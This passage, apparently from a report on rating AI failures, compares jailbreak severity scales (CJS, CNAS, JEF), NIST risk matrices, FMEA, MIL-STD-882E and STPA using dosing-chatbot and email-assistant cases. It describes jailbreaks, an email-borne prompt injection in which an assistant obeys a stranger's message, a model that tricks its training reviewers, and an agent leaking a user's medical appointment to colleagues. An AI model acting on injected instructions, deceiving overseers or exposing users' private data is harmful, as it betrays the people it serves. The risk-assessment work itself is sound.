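The total also sets a minimum level, which raters can raise if they think the rubric understates the danger but can't lower. They can raise it if a single output would require a response by itself, such as a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. This corrects a weakness in the breadth axis, where a technique that finds only one vulnerability scores 0 even if millions of computers have that vulnerability. Raters can also raise the level if a jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other known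 ones, or if no near-term mitigation exists.

The floor stops a developer from calculating a rating and then lowering it because it is inconvenient. A developer who wanted a lower rating would have to dispute the axis scores instead, most obviously the one for capability gain, because a zero there determines the rating by itself.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a simple SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials gets CJS-0. The Amazon jailbreak would probably get CJS-0 too, since Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could do everything in the report.

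### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Three examples involving Log4Shell show how time changes a rating. Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that a vast number of Java programs use. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Two of the examples imagine a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then. The capability gain is large because the attacker gets a previously unknown way into a huge number of servers. If the jailbreak technique found only this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, but a rater could still raise the final level because Log4j was so widely used.

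In the remaining example, someone jailbreaks a present-day model, which finds the same flaw, Log4Shell. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak gets CJS-0 without the rater scoring the other three axes. The model did the same thing in each case, and the level changed only because public tools had improved.

By contrast, Log4Shell still has the CVSS base score of 10.0 it received in 2021, because an unpatched server is as vulnerable now as it was then. The two ratings don't conflict, because CVSS rates the flaw itself and CJS rates how much the jailbreak helps someone find it.

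Publicity can therefore move a CJS level in either direction. A jailbreak technique's discoverability score rises if the technique leaks, and its capability gain falls if the flaw it helped find becomes public. The days just after a disclosure would be the hardest to rate, because the flaw is public but many owners have not yet patched their servers. During that time, a model that writes a working exploit a day sooner than a human could is still valuable to an attacker.

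### CNAS's four axes

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It rates jailbreaks on universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality ranges from a jailbreak that works for a single prompt to one that works across several domains, such as hacking and biological weapons. Unlocks measures how dangerous the material the model provides is, and diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

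Depth, which has no direct equivalent in CJS, records whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, for a longer conversation or for a long task the model carries out as an agent. An attacker can do more with a model that keeps cooperating while it searches a network and tries different approaches than with a model that gives one forbidden answer. Depth can also change soon after a jailbreak is discovered, so an early rating can quickly go out of date. CNAS cites Anthropic's report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days.

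Like Anthropic, CNAS compares what a jailbreak provides with what is already available. The bottom of its unlocks axis covers both mild content and capabilities that people can get elsewhere. A jailbreak that works across many domains would get a high rating for universality despite a low rating for unlocks, even if its discoverers had demonstrated it only on something harmless.

CNAS also wants the government to do the rating. Under its proposal, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it and test it on other companies' models. Depending on the assessment, the response would range from patching the jailbreak to checking users' identities or cutting off public access.

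However, CNAS gives no rule for combining the four axes. Two officials could agree on every rating and still disagree about whether a narrow, deep jailbreak is worse than a broad, shallow one. In the Fable 5 dispute, the process might have helped more than the axes. If a government laboratory had reproduced Amazon's results and tested other models the same way before the order went out, both sides would have argued from the same evidence.

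### 0DIN's formula

0DIN runs a bug bounty programme that pays outside researchers to report flaws in AI models. Its scoring system is set out in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, reports that 0DIN relies on the system to sort hundreds of submissions a month.

JEF produces a score from 0 to 10 with one formula:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × retargetability + 0.3 × fidelity)

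Each term lies between 0 and 1. "Vendors" and "models" are the shares of tested companies and models that the technique defeats. Retargetability is the share of forbidden subjects the technique works on, and fidelity is the average quality of the forbidden output. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with an average fidelity of 80%. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

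JEF's main advantage is that people can repeat the measurement. Software checks how much prohibited content an answer contains and scores a full set of instructions higher than a passing mention of an ingredient. Two researchers with the same outputs should get the same score without agreeing about what attackers could do last month. Most of the inputs are also proportions rather than ranks, so multiplying them by weights is less arbitrary, although 0DIN still had to choose the weights.

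But the score can be a poor guide to harm. 0DIN intends it to reflect how dangerous the outputs are, yet fidelity measures their detail and accuracy. One standard test is to get the model to reproduce part of the opening chapter of a Harry Potter novel, and another is to get it to give instructions for a nerve agent. Suppose a jailbreak gets every tested model to recite the Harry Potter passage perfectly and does nothing else. Its retargetability is 0, and it scores 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.3) = 7.0. Another jailbreak, also with a retargetability of 0, gets complete nerve-agent instructions from only one of ten models and one of five vendors. It scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0 + 0.3) = 3.65.

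JEF couldn't have settled the Fable 5 dispute either, because its seven test subjects cover drugs, chemical and biological weapons, gene editing and copyright, but not cyberattacks.

| | CJS | CNAS | JEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Cyberattacks | Any domain | The subjects of its tests |
| Breadth | Tasks and targets | Prompts and domains | Vendors, models and subjects |
| Effect if other tools offer the same output | Zero gain ends the scoring | Lower rating for unlocks | None |
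| Effect if the technique is public | Higher score | Higher rating for diffusion | None |
| Combining the parts | Sum, which raters may then raise | No formula | Weighted average |

A technique that works on many companies' models scores higher under JEF because more safeguards have failed. It could score lower under CJS, since each company could point out that attackers can get the same output from its rivals, which reduces the capability gain.

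### The case for a moving baseline

Anthropic's comparison with existing tools has a sound basis, because blocking an exploit in one model does little to protect anyone if an attacker can get the same exploit from five others. Blocking it also hinders defenders, who use these models to find and repair flaws in their own software. The classifier that ended the dispute, for example, now interrupts programmers who are doing nothing wrong. Anthropic argues that when many widely available models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable 5 find and fix it too.

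A fixed baseline would also become less useful over time. Almost any current model that helps with security work would show a large capability gain over the tools of 2021, and if every jailbreak is rated high, a developer cannot use the ratings to decide which one to fix first. Even the official who defended the export order compared Fable 5 with rival models, arguing that it was a special case because they were less capable.

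The argument assumes an attacker who can choose between tools, so it fails when the harm has no attacker. In the dosing case, a patient asks one chatbot and gets a dangerous answer. That answer is just as dangerous to the patient even if four other chatbots would have made the same mistake. Developers who applied the zero-gain rule to ordinary errors as well as jailbreaks would excuse any fault that was common enough.

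### When every lab points to its rivals

Even for attacks, the comparison can go wrong when several developers use it at once. Suppose three labs each release a model that can find a kind of flaw that no earlier tool could, and someone jailbreaks all three. Each lab tests the other two models, gets the same output and rates its own jailbreak CJS-0. All three labs have measured correctly, but none of the ratings reflect the important capability that attackers have gained. If the labs had compared their models with the tools that existed before the three releases, all three ratings would have been high.

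A developer's own earlier releases can lower the baseline gain in the same way. Anthropic names eight models as able to reproduce the exploit demonstration, and five of them are its own. The result would be the same without those five, because GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also reproduce it. In another case, though, a company might find that only its own previous model matched the output, and score the jailbreak at zero because of a capability it had released a few months earlier.

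A rating also depends on whether the existing tools include what rival models provide only after a jailbreak. Anthropic counts "other, weaker AI models" among those tools, which leaves the question open. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but an attacker could get past those on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. If raters counted jailbroken rivals as existing tools, the weakest safeguards in the industry would set the baseline for every model. Anything an attacker could get from Grok for $300 would then add nothing to the severity rating of a Fable 5 jailbreak.

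Dollar figures like FAR.AI's could improve the ratings. A jailbreak that costs $3,000 is ten times as expensive as one that costs $300, but the ease axis doesn't show how much easier a 3 is than a 2. Costs would also show an advantage to attackers that a yes-or-no comparison misses. Two models may produce the same exploit, but if one does it for a hundredth of the price, an attacker can afford a hundred times as many attempts.

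The zero-gain rule also creates a problem for people who report jailbreaks. A careful researcher may demonstrate a technique on a fairly harmless task and stop there. If raters score only that demonstration, the technique gets CJS-0 before anyone considers its breadth, even though it might unlock something much worse. Raters could avoid this by testing what else the technique unlocks before they score it.

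The comparison is still useful, because a developer deciding how urgently to block an output needs to know whether attackers can already get it elsewhere. But a CJS-0 means little to an outsider without the date, a list of the tools compared and a note on whether their safeguards were on. A separate rating of the harm the output could cause, regardless of its source, would also keep a dangerous capability on record after it became common. Raters would need to repeat the comparison when tools disappear as well as when they improve, because a company can withdraw a model it hosts or tighten its safeguards, although nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

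Someone also has to choose the baseline, and developers have an interest in which one is chosen. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that labs listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is one candidate to set a common baseline. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described the choice of baseline as an open question that might benefit from a shared approach across the industry.

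The forum has since proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the system would grade jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of the four CJS axes. A common system could stop each lab from choosing the comparison that suits it, but it would not by itself solve the problem of the three labs, because the forum's members build many of the models that raise the baseline.

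## Treating AI failure as an organisation's risk: the NIST approach

Risk managers start from the organisation that uses a system, so in their view the severity of a failure depends on where it happens. If an AI system mixes up two people with similar names, the mistake is a nuisance when the system sends appointment reminders, but it can kill when the system matches patients with blood for transfusion.

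NIST's guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30, defines the severity of a vulnerability as the relative importance of fixing it, and says that severity generally depends on context. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) adds that customers may not realise that their use creates risks the developer never considered.

The argument is weaker when the victims have no connection to the organisation using the model. Instructions for a nerve agent are about equally dangerous whichever company's chatbot provides them. A developer also has to make the release decision before most of the model's uses exist.

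### Likelihood and impact in SP 800-30

An assessor first estimates how likely an event is to happen, then how likely it is to do harm if it happens. A lookup table combines the two into an overall likelihood. The assessor also rates the impact, and another table combines impact with overall likelihood to give the risk. Every scale has the same five levels.

| Level | Frequency of an error or accident | Impact |
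|---|---|---|
| Very High | More than 100 times a year | Several severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | 10 to 100 times a year | One severe or catastrophic effect, such as a death, a major financial loss or the loss of a primary function |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 times a year | A serious effect, such as a significant injury that does not threaten life |
| Low | Less than once a year but more than once in ten years | A limited effect, such as a minor injury or a minor financial loss |
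| Very Low | Less than once in ten years | A negligible effect |

For attacks, NIST gives no frequencies. The assessor considers the attacker's intentions, abilities and choice of targets, and picks a level from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". The final table is the same for attacks and accidents, and it treats High and Very High likelihood alike:

| Impact | Risk if likelihood is High or Very High | Risk if likelihood is Moderate | Risk if likelihood is Low | Risk if likelihood is Very Low |
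|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | Very High | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very Low |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Very Low |
| Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Very Low |

In the email case, a law firm that loses its clients' secrets could face a major financial loss, which is a High impact. A florist might lose only a list of orders, which is a Low impact. If an attack is highly likely at both, the risk is High for the law firm and Low for the florist, even though the flaw has the same CVSS base score.

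The risk rating is never higher than the impact rating, so an error with a Low impact is at most a Low risk, even if a chatbot makes it a million times a day. NIST warns that when the same risk materialises repeatedly, the total harm can exceed the harm assessed for a single event, and suggests assessing such risks at the level of the whole organisation.

NIST has a separate severity scale for vulnerabilities, based partly on whether a fix exists. Its top level covers an exposed flaw with severe consequences that nobody plans to fix or knows how to fix. Assessors can use this rating when they estimate how likely an attack is to do harm, so the lack of a patch can raise the likelihood without changing the impact.

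### The dosing case in a hospital and at a chatbot company

Suppose a hospital's staff ask the dosing chatbot 200 questions a day and one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, which gives about seven dangerous answers a year. Suppose pharmacists catch 19 out of 20 of these, and the one they miss harms a patient. The company's public chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers a day, or 36,500 a year, and we assume that 1 in 100 of those harms someone.

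| | Hospital | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers a year | About 7 (Moderate) | 36,500 (Very High) |
| Share that harm a patient | 1 in 20 (Low) | 1 in 100 (Very Low) |
| Overall likelihood | Low | Low |
| Impact of one harmful answer | High | High |
| **Risk, rating each answer separately** | **Low** | **Low** |
| Patients harmed a year | About 0.4 | 365 |
| **Risk, rating a year's harm together** | **Low** | **Very High** |

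The ratings in the second row treat NIST's scores from 0 to 100 as percentages, which is one possible reading. On that reading, the two-step method gives both organisations a Low risk, although the company harms a thousand times as many people. The lookup table combines a Very High chance of a dangerous answer and a Very Low chance of harm into a Low overall likelihood, without accounting for the number of answers.

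The last row compares the number of harmed patients directly with the frequency scale. The hospital has fewer than one harmed patient a year, which is Low. The company has more than 100, which is Very High, and its impact also becomes Very High if several of those patients die. NIST lets assessors consider an event's frequency when the event is almost certain to happen, and they almost have to for a chatbot that gets a million questions a day.

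If the hospital connects the model directly to its infusion pumps, without a pharmacist's check, the model still gives about seven dangerous answers a year, but each is almost certain to do harm. The overall likelihood and the risk both rise to High.

That overall likelihood is higher than the Moderate likelihood of getting a dangerous answer. This would be impossible with real probabilities, because dangerous answers that cause harm can't be more common than dangerous answers. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that its likelihoods are scores based on evidence and judgement, not likelihoods in the strict sense.

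### What the AI Risk Management Framework adds

SP 800-30 is a guide to information security. It covers accidents as well as attacks, but defines impact as harm from the disclosure, alteration, destruction or loss of information, or from a system becoming unavailable. A wrong dose fits this definition poorly, only slightly better than it fits CVSS.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, has no such restriction. It covers harm to people, communities, organisations, society and the environment, whatever the cause. NIST also points out that the people harmed may not be the system's users. In the hospital example, a nurse uses the system, but a wrong dose would harm the patient.

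The framework divides the work into four functions. In the hospital, they might look like this:

- **Govern:** managers decide who is responsible for the chatbot and who can switch it off.
- **Map:** staff record what they use it for and which patients a mistake could hurt.
- **Measure:** testers check its answers against the hospital's own list of drugs.
- **Manage:** managers use the results to decide whether to add a check, restrict the chatbot to certain drugs or withdraw it.

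The NIST framework has no fixed scale for rating risk. It also does not prescribe a risk tolerance (how much risk an organisation is ready to accept), because the right level depends on the use, the law and the organisation's priorities. Two hospitals could both follow the framework, measure the same error rate and reach opposite decisions. The framework's firmest instruction is that development and deployment should stop safely when risks are unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present.

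NIST is cautious about scores because experts don't agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk, and because people can oversimplify or game the measures they have. But organisations still have to choose what to fix first. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) complain in *CORTEX* that without a scoring method, an engineer can't tell whether a chatbot's false statements are more dangerous than a recommendation system whose performance is drifting. Some regulators are developing tiers for their own sectors. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has a framework for bank examiners that includes an illustrative method for sorting AI uses into risk tiers.

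### The Generative AI Profile

In July 2024, NIST published a companion to the framework for generative AI, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile or AI 600-1. It has twelve categories of risk:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
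| Confabulation | False statements presented with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from heavy use of computing resources |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, unequal performance and overly uniform outputs |
| Human-AI configuration | Problems in how people relate to AI, such as relying on it too much |
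| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or poorly vetted parts from suppliers |

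The categories are a checklist, not a ranking. Some name a cause of harm and others name a result, so a single failure can belong to several. The dosing case is confabulation, and also a human-AI configuration problem if nurses have stopped questioning the chatbot. The email case belongs to both information security and data privacy. An organisation that counted its failures by category would count both twice.

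NIST doesn't rate the categories, explaining that some risks are still unknown and others are hard to estimate because generative AI has so many users and uses, outsiders can't see the training data, and the science of measuring AI is immature. The profile also leaves out speculative risks from more advanced systems. It asks organisations to define their own risk tiers, considering factors such as threats to public safety, psychological effects and the possibility of malicious use. It also asks them to set minimum standards that a system must meet before deployment, and to plan how to halt one that poses an unacceptable risk.

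The profile recognises that when many organisations use the same model, they can all suffer the same failure at once, which a single organisation's assessment can miss. If 500 hospitals used the dosing chatbot in the way described above, each could correctly report a Low risk, but together they would harm about 180 patients a year. Someone with a view across all 500 would have to add up the harm to find that total.

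### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

SP 800-30 dates from September 2012, and in March 2026 NIST still listed no later revision. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. That instruction concerns the framework, but three of the profile's categories (information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias) cover similar topics. In August 2026, NIST's website still described the framework's revision as in progress.

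The additions to the framework so far concern particular sectors and kinds of risk. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, which it announced on its main *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The note is an early step towards guidance for infrastructure operators.

NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced a draft in October on reporting technology risks, including those from AI, to senior managers. The draft encourages organisations to describe these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other business risks. That could help a hospital choose between repairing a chatbot and a roof, but the hospital could easily end up counting a patient's injury as the cost of a lawsuit.

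In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents. It gives assessors a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. Both drafts call AI "super intelligence", following a presidential order in September that Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The term doesn't imply that the drafts are about systems more capable than people.

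### Cox's case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that combines likelihood and impact. NIST's matrix avoids multiplying ranks, the practice Krisper criticised. But Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that risk matrices can give the same rating to very different risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

NIST's own table can do both. Suppose a company defines a Moderate impact as a loss of $10,000 to $100,000, and a High impact as a loss of $100,000 to $1 million. It has two faulty AI systems, and applies NIST's frequency scale directly to the losses:

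| | Purchasing agent | Refund chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Losses in ten years | 9 | 11 |
| Cost of each loss | $900,000 | $11,000 |
| Average cost a year | $810,000 | $12,100 |
| Likelihood | Low | Moderate |
| Impact | High | Moderate |
| Risk | Low | Moderate |

The matrix ranks the chatbot above the purchasing agent, although the agent costs 67 times as much. If the company instead used NIST's two-step method and treated every error as certain to cause a loss, it would rate both systems Moderate.

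Cox showed that such mistakes can be systematic when severe events are rarer than mild ones. In one of Cox's examples, likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a risk Medium if either number is above 0.5, and Low if both are below. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.1 is rated Medium, though the product of the two is only 0.065. A risk with a likelihood of 0.38 and an impact of 0.37 is rated Low, but its product is 0.14, more than twice as large. Every Low risk in the example is larger than every Medium one, so a manager would do better to choose at random than to follow the matrix. AI failures may often follow a similar pattern, with many small errors and a few disasters.

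Defenders of matrices for triage reply that Cox's comparison requires numbers that assessors rarely have at the start. A company that knew its purchasing agent lost $810,000 a year wouldn't need a matrix. NIST similarly considers verbal ratings suitable for early assessments when information is vague and uncertain. It adds that precise estimates can take more of experts' time than they are worth, and that words make results easier to explain to decision-makers.

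This is a reasonable defence of using a matrix to decide which risks deserve a closer look, but in the example the purchasing agent would never be chosen for closer study. A company could reduce the danger of such omissions by making a rough numerical estimate for every failure with a High or Very High impact, whatever its likelihood, though how well people can make such estimates is a separate problem. The objection to ranks also applies to the risk priority numbers that safety engineers calculate by multiplying ranks together.

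### Sixty-four observable factors

Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, try to replace general impressions in the ratings with facts that someone can check. An assessor asks whether anyone has tested an AI system for bias, how diverse the affected population is and how often similar incidents have happened, instead of asking how likely the system is to discriminate. The framework has 64 such factors, divided between likelihood and impact. Murphy and Matthews argue that teams under pressure to launch a product tend to underestimate its risks, and that written evidence makes this harder to hide.

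As a rule of thumb, a rating starts at 1 and rises by one point for each relevant factor, up to 5. In the example given, a system that could expose data has many users, and the data is very sensitive and very valuable. Those three factors bring the impact rating to at least 4. Assessors may depart from the rule when a factor applies only partly or when factors interact.

The formula for the final score is:

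Risk = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness ÷ 5)

Control effectiveness, also rated from 1 to 5, is how well the existing safeguards work. Suppose the hospital's chatbot has a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 5. If the assessor gives the pharmacists' checks a 3, the risk is 3 × 5 × 0.4 = 6. A rating of 4 lowers the risk to 3, and a 5 lowers it to zero, even though a mistake could still kill someone. The formula multiplies ranks, so Krisper's objection applies. The safeguard rating can also outweigh all the evidence about the system.

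Nobody has yet shown that the method improves ratings. Murphy and Matthews say it still needs testing in real organisations, including to see whether it reduces incidents or leads to better decisions. The list of factors may be more useful than the score because it can show an organisation what to do next. For example, a hospital that discovers nobody has tested its chatbot on children's doses knows to run that test, whatever the score.

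## Treating AI failure as a safety hazard: FMEA, MIL-STD-882E and STPA

Safety engineers trace harm through the whole system a product is part of, including the people who use it. They would treat the hospital's dosing chatbot, nurses, pharmacists and infusion pumps as one system, because a wrong dose from the chatbot injures a patient only if the nurses, pharmacists and pumps all fail to stop it.

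They argue for this approach because many accidents involve neither an attacker nor a broken part. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that manages a calendar. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues. Reading a calendar, moving a meeting and sending an email are all part of the agent's job, but together they reveal the user's illness to the office. As in the email case, private information reaches the wrong people, though a security team would find no attacker.

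Khlaaf adds that a safety assessment also covers harm from a system that does exactly what its designers intended.

### FMEA: severity, occurrence and detection

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part of a product or step of a process can fail, with the causes and effects, and ranks each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Severity is how bad the effect is, occurrence is how often the failure happens, and detection is how likely it is to go unnoticed. The team multiplies the three ranks to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and usually starts with the failures that have the highest numbers. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* applies this scoring to healthcare software.

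Radiotherapy departments use FMEA to look for errors in treatment, so their scales are a natural choice for the dosing case. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), from an international group of particle-therapy specialists, assigns the lowest occurrence rank, 1, to a failure rate of 0.01%. This is the chatbot's error rate of 1 in 10,000. The table shows the result, with plausible guesses for the other ranks.

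| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot gives a dangerous dose, counted per answer | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| The same failure, counted per day | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Hospital chatbot gives a dangerous dose, with pharmacists checking | 10 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Public chatbot cuts off the end of an answer | 3 | 7 | 5 | 105 |

An error that could kill someone ranks just below a nuisance if the team rates its likelihood per answer, but it gets the highest possible score if the team rates it per day, because at a million questions a day the chatbot is certain to make the error. A team that doesn't state which unit it is using can get either result.

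The PTCOG report describes its scores as ordinal and assigned by experts, so Krisper's objection to multiplying ranks applies. The car industry stopped multiplying them in 2019, when its American and German trade bodies, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook. Engineers now look up the three ranks in a table that gives a high, medium or low action priority. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. A failure ranked 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 3 for detection has the same product, 108, as one ranked 3, 4 and 9, but the first is far more harmful and gets a high priority, while the second gets a low one. Where companies had acted only on products above a cut-off, the change also removed the temptation for teams to avoid work by lowering one rank by a point.

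One of the handbook's occurrence scales gives a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 a rank of 4. On that scale, the public chatbot's error ranks 4 for occurrence. It also ranks 10 for both severity and detection, so it is a high priority. The team must then improve the controls or record why the existing ones are good enough.

### FMEA on AI systems

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the list of failures to data, models, tools, staff and governance, and links these failures to warning signs and controls. For example, if someone introduces an error while updating the documents a chatbot searches, the chatbot can repeat that error to users. An agent can also fail in planning its actions or carrying them out.

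The ranks are much harder to assign to failures that nobody has measured. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a model that learns to trick the people who review its training. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. The entry is a useful reminder to look for the problem, but "low but non-zero" could mean one model in ten or one in a million.

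Boston, Hanson and colleagues (*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, 2026) tested a version of FMEA on an audit agent. They replaced FMEA's detection factor with the breadth and duration of a failure's effects, and sorted failures into four severity levels. The agent ran 220 times on 120 sets of synthetic documents, some with planted errors. Fixed rules sent 243 findings to a person and left 10,210 to automatic tracking, so people had to review one finding in 43.

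However, the monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the agent's stages fitted together hid the difference. A triage system can't rate failures that its monitors miss, so the reduction in workload doesn't show that the rules picked out the most harmful mistakes.

### MIL-STD-882E: control in place of probability

The Department of Defense sorts hazards by their worst possible effect on people, money or the environment. The table follows the 2012 edition of MIL-STD-882E but leaves out the environmental criteria. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended version, Change 1, as current.

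| Severity category | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | An injury or illness that costs at least one day's work | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | A lesser injury or illness | Under $100,000 |

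For most hazards, engineers combine the severity category with a probability level in a risk matrix. The Department considers this inadequate for software, because engineers can't use historical data to estimate how often a software function will fail, as they can for hardware. Instead, they assign the software a control category based on how much control it has and what could stop a mistake from becoming an accident. This category and the severity category together give an index from 1 to 5. The hospital examples below are invented.

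| Control category | Example | Index if Catastrophic | Index if Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: nothing can step in before harm occurs | The chatbot sets an infusion pump directly | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in | The pump waits while a separate program checks the dose | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant: someone or something else must complete the command, with independent back-ups | A pharmacist approves each dose, and the pump has a fixed upper limit | 2 | 3 |
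| 4. Influential: the software informs a decision | A doctor reads the chatbot's answer alongside other sources | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | The chatbot drafts the staff newsletter | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. An index of 1 requires them to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test its safety in depth. An index of 4 requires only safety testing, and an index of 5 requires no further safety work. The Department stresses that the index is not a measure of risk. But if a team doesn't finish the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

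New permissions can therefore change an AI agent's rating even if the model stays the same. The chatbot's index goes from 3 to 1 when the hospital connects it to the pump, although its error rate is still 1 in 10,000. In AIVSS, by contrast, autonomy is only one of ten factors.

The Department's categories fit the email assistant less well because they concern control over hardware. Read literally, they put the assistant in category 5. Suppose a company applies them to files and mail instead, and a theft would cost it $5 million, which is Critical. An assistant that sends files by itself then has an index of 1. The index rises to 2 if a separate filter must check each message before it is sent, and to 3 if the user must give approval and there are independent back-ups.

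The code analysis for index 1 is a bigger problem. Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, and that many methods for checking ordinary software don't carry over to models. However well a language model did in tests, a developer who gave it control over a dangerous machine might be unable to complete the analysis and would then have to record a High risk.

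That seems a sensible default for a new agent that controls a weapon or a pump. The Department's reason for setting probability aside is weaker for a chatbot that answers a million questions a day, because its operator can measure how often it fails. But a chatbot with a low average failure rate could still always be wrong about a particular drug.

The Department also ranks remedies. The best is to design the hazard out, then to change the design to reduce it, then to add engineered safeguards, and then to add warning devices. Signs, procedures and training come last, and engineers should avoid relying on them alone for Catastrophic or Critical hazards. A notice under the chatbot's answer telling patients to ask a doctor counts as a sign.

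### ISO 26262: can the driver avoid the harm?

Car makers use ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, to rate hazards on severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how common the dangerous driving situation is, and controllability is how easily the driver or others nearby can avoid the harm. Together, the ratings give a safety level from A to D or show that ordinary quality control is enough. A hazard reaches D, the strictest level, only if it could kill, arises in common situations and is hard to avoid. How often the faulty part fails doesn't affect the level, though stricter levels require more work to prevent failures. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car standard alongside the military one, which has little detail on how to match remedies to levels of risk.

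Controllability is a useful idea for AI failures. A nurse may notice a tenfold error in the dose of a common drug, but a patient at home probably won't. In the email case, the user cannot stop the theft if the assistant sends the files without showing anything on screen.

### STPA, step by step

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in the late 2000s, according to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*. The method rests on the idea that most accidents in complex software systems begin with unsafe interactions and poor control rather than a broken component. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) says this idea reshaped the field.

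The analyst begins with the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable. In the email case, these include outsiders getting the user's confidential files and the user losing business because a file doesn't arrive. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that could lead to these losses, such as the assistant having sent files to someone the user hasn't approved. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the assistant must send files only to people the user has approved.

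The second step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. The company's administrator sets the assistant's permissions, the user gives it tasks, and the assistant opens and sends files. Commands go down the diagram and information comes back up. An incoming email should count as information, but the assistant treats it as a command, which gives a stranger the same power as the user.

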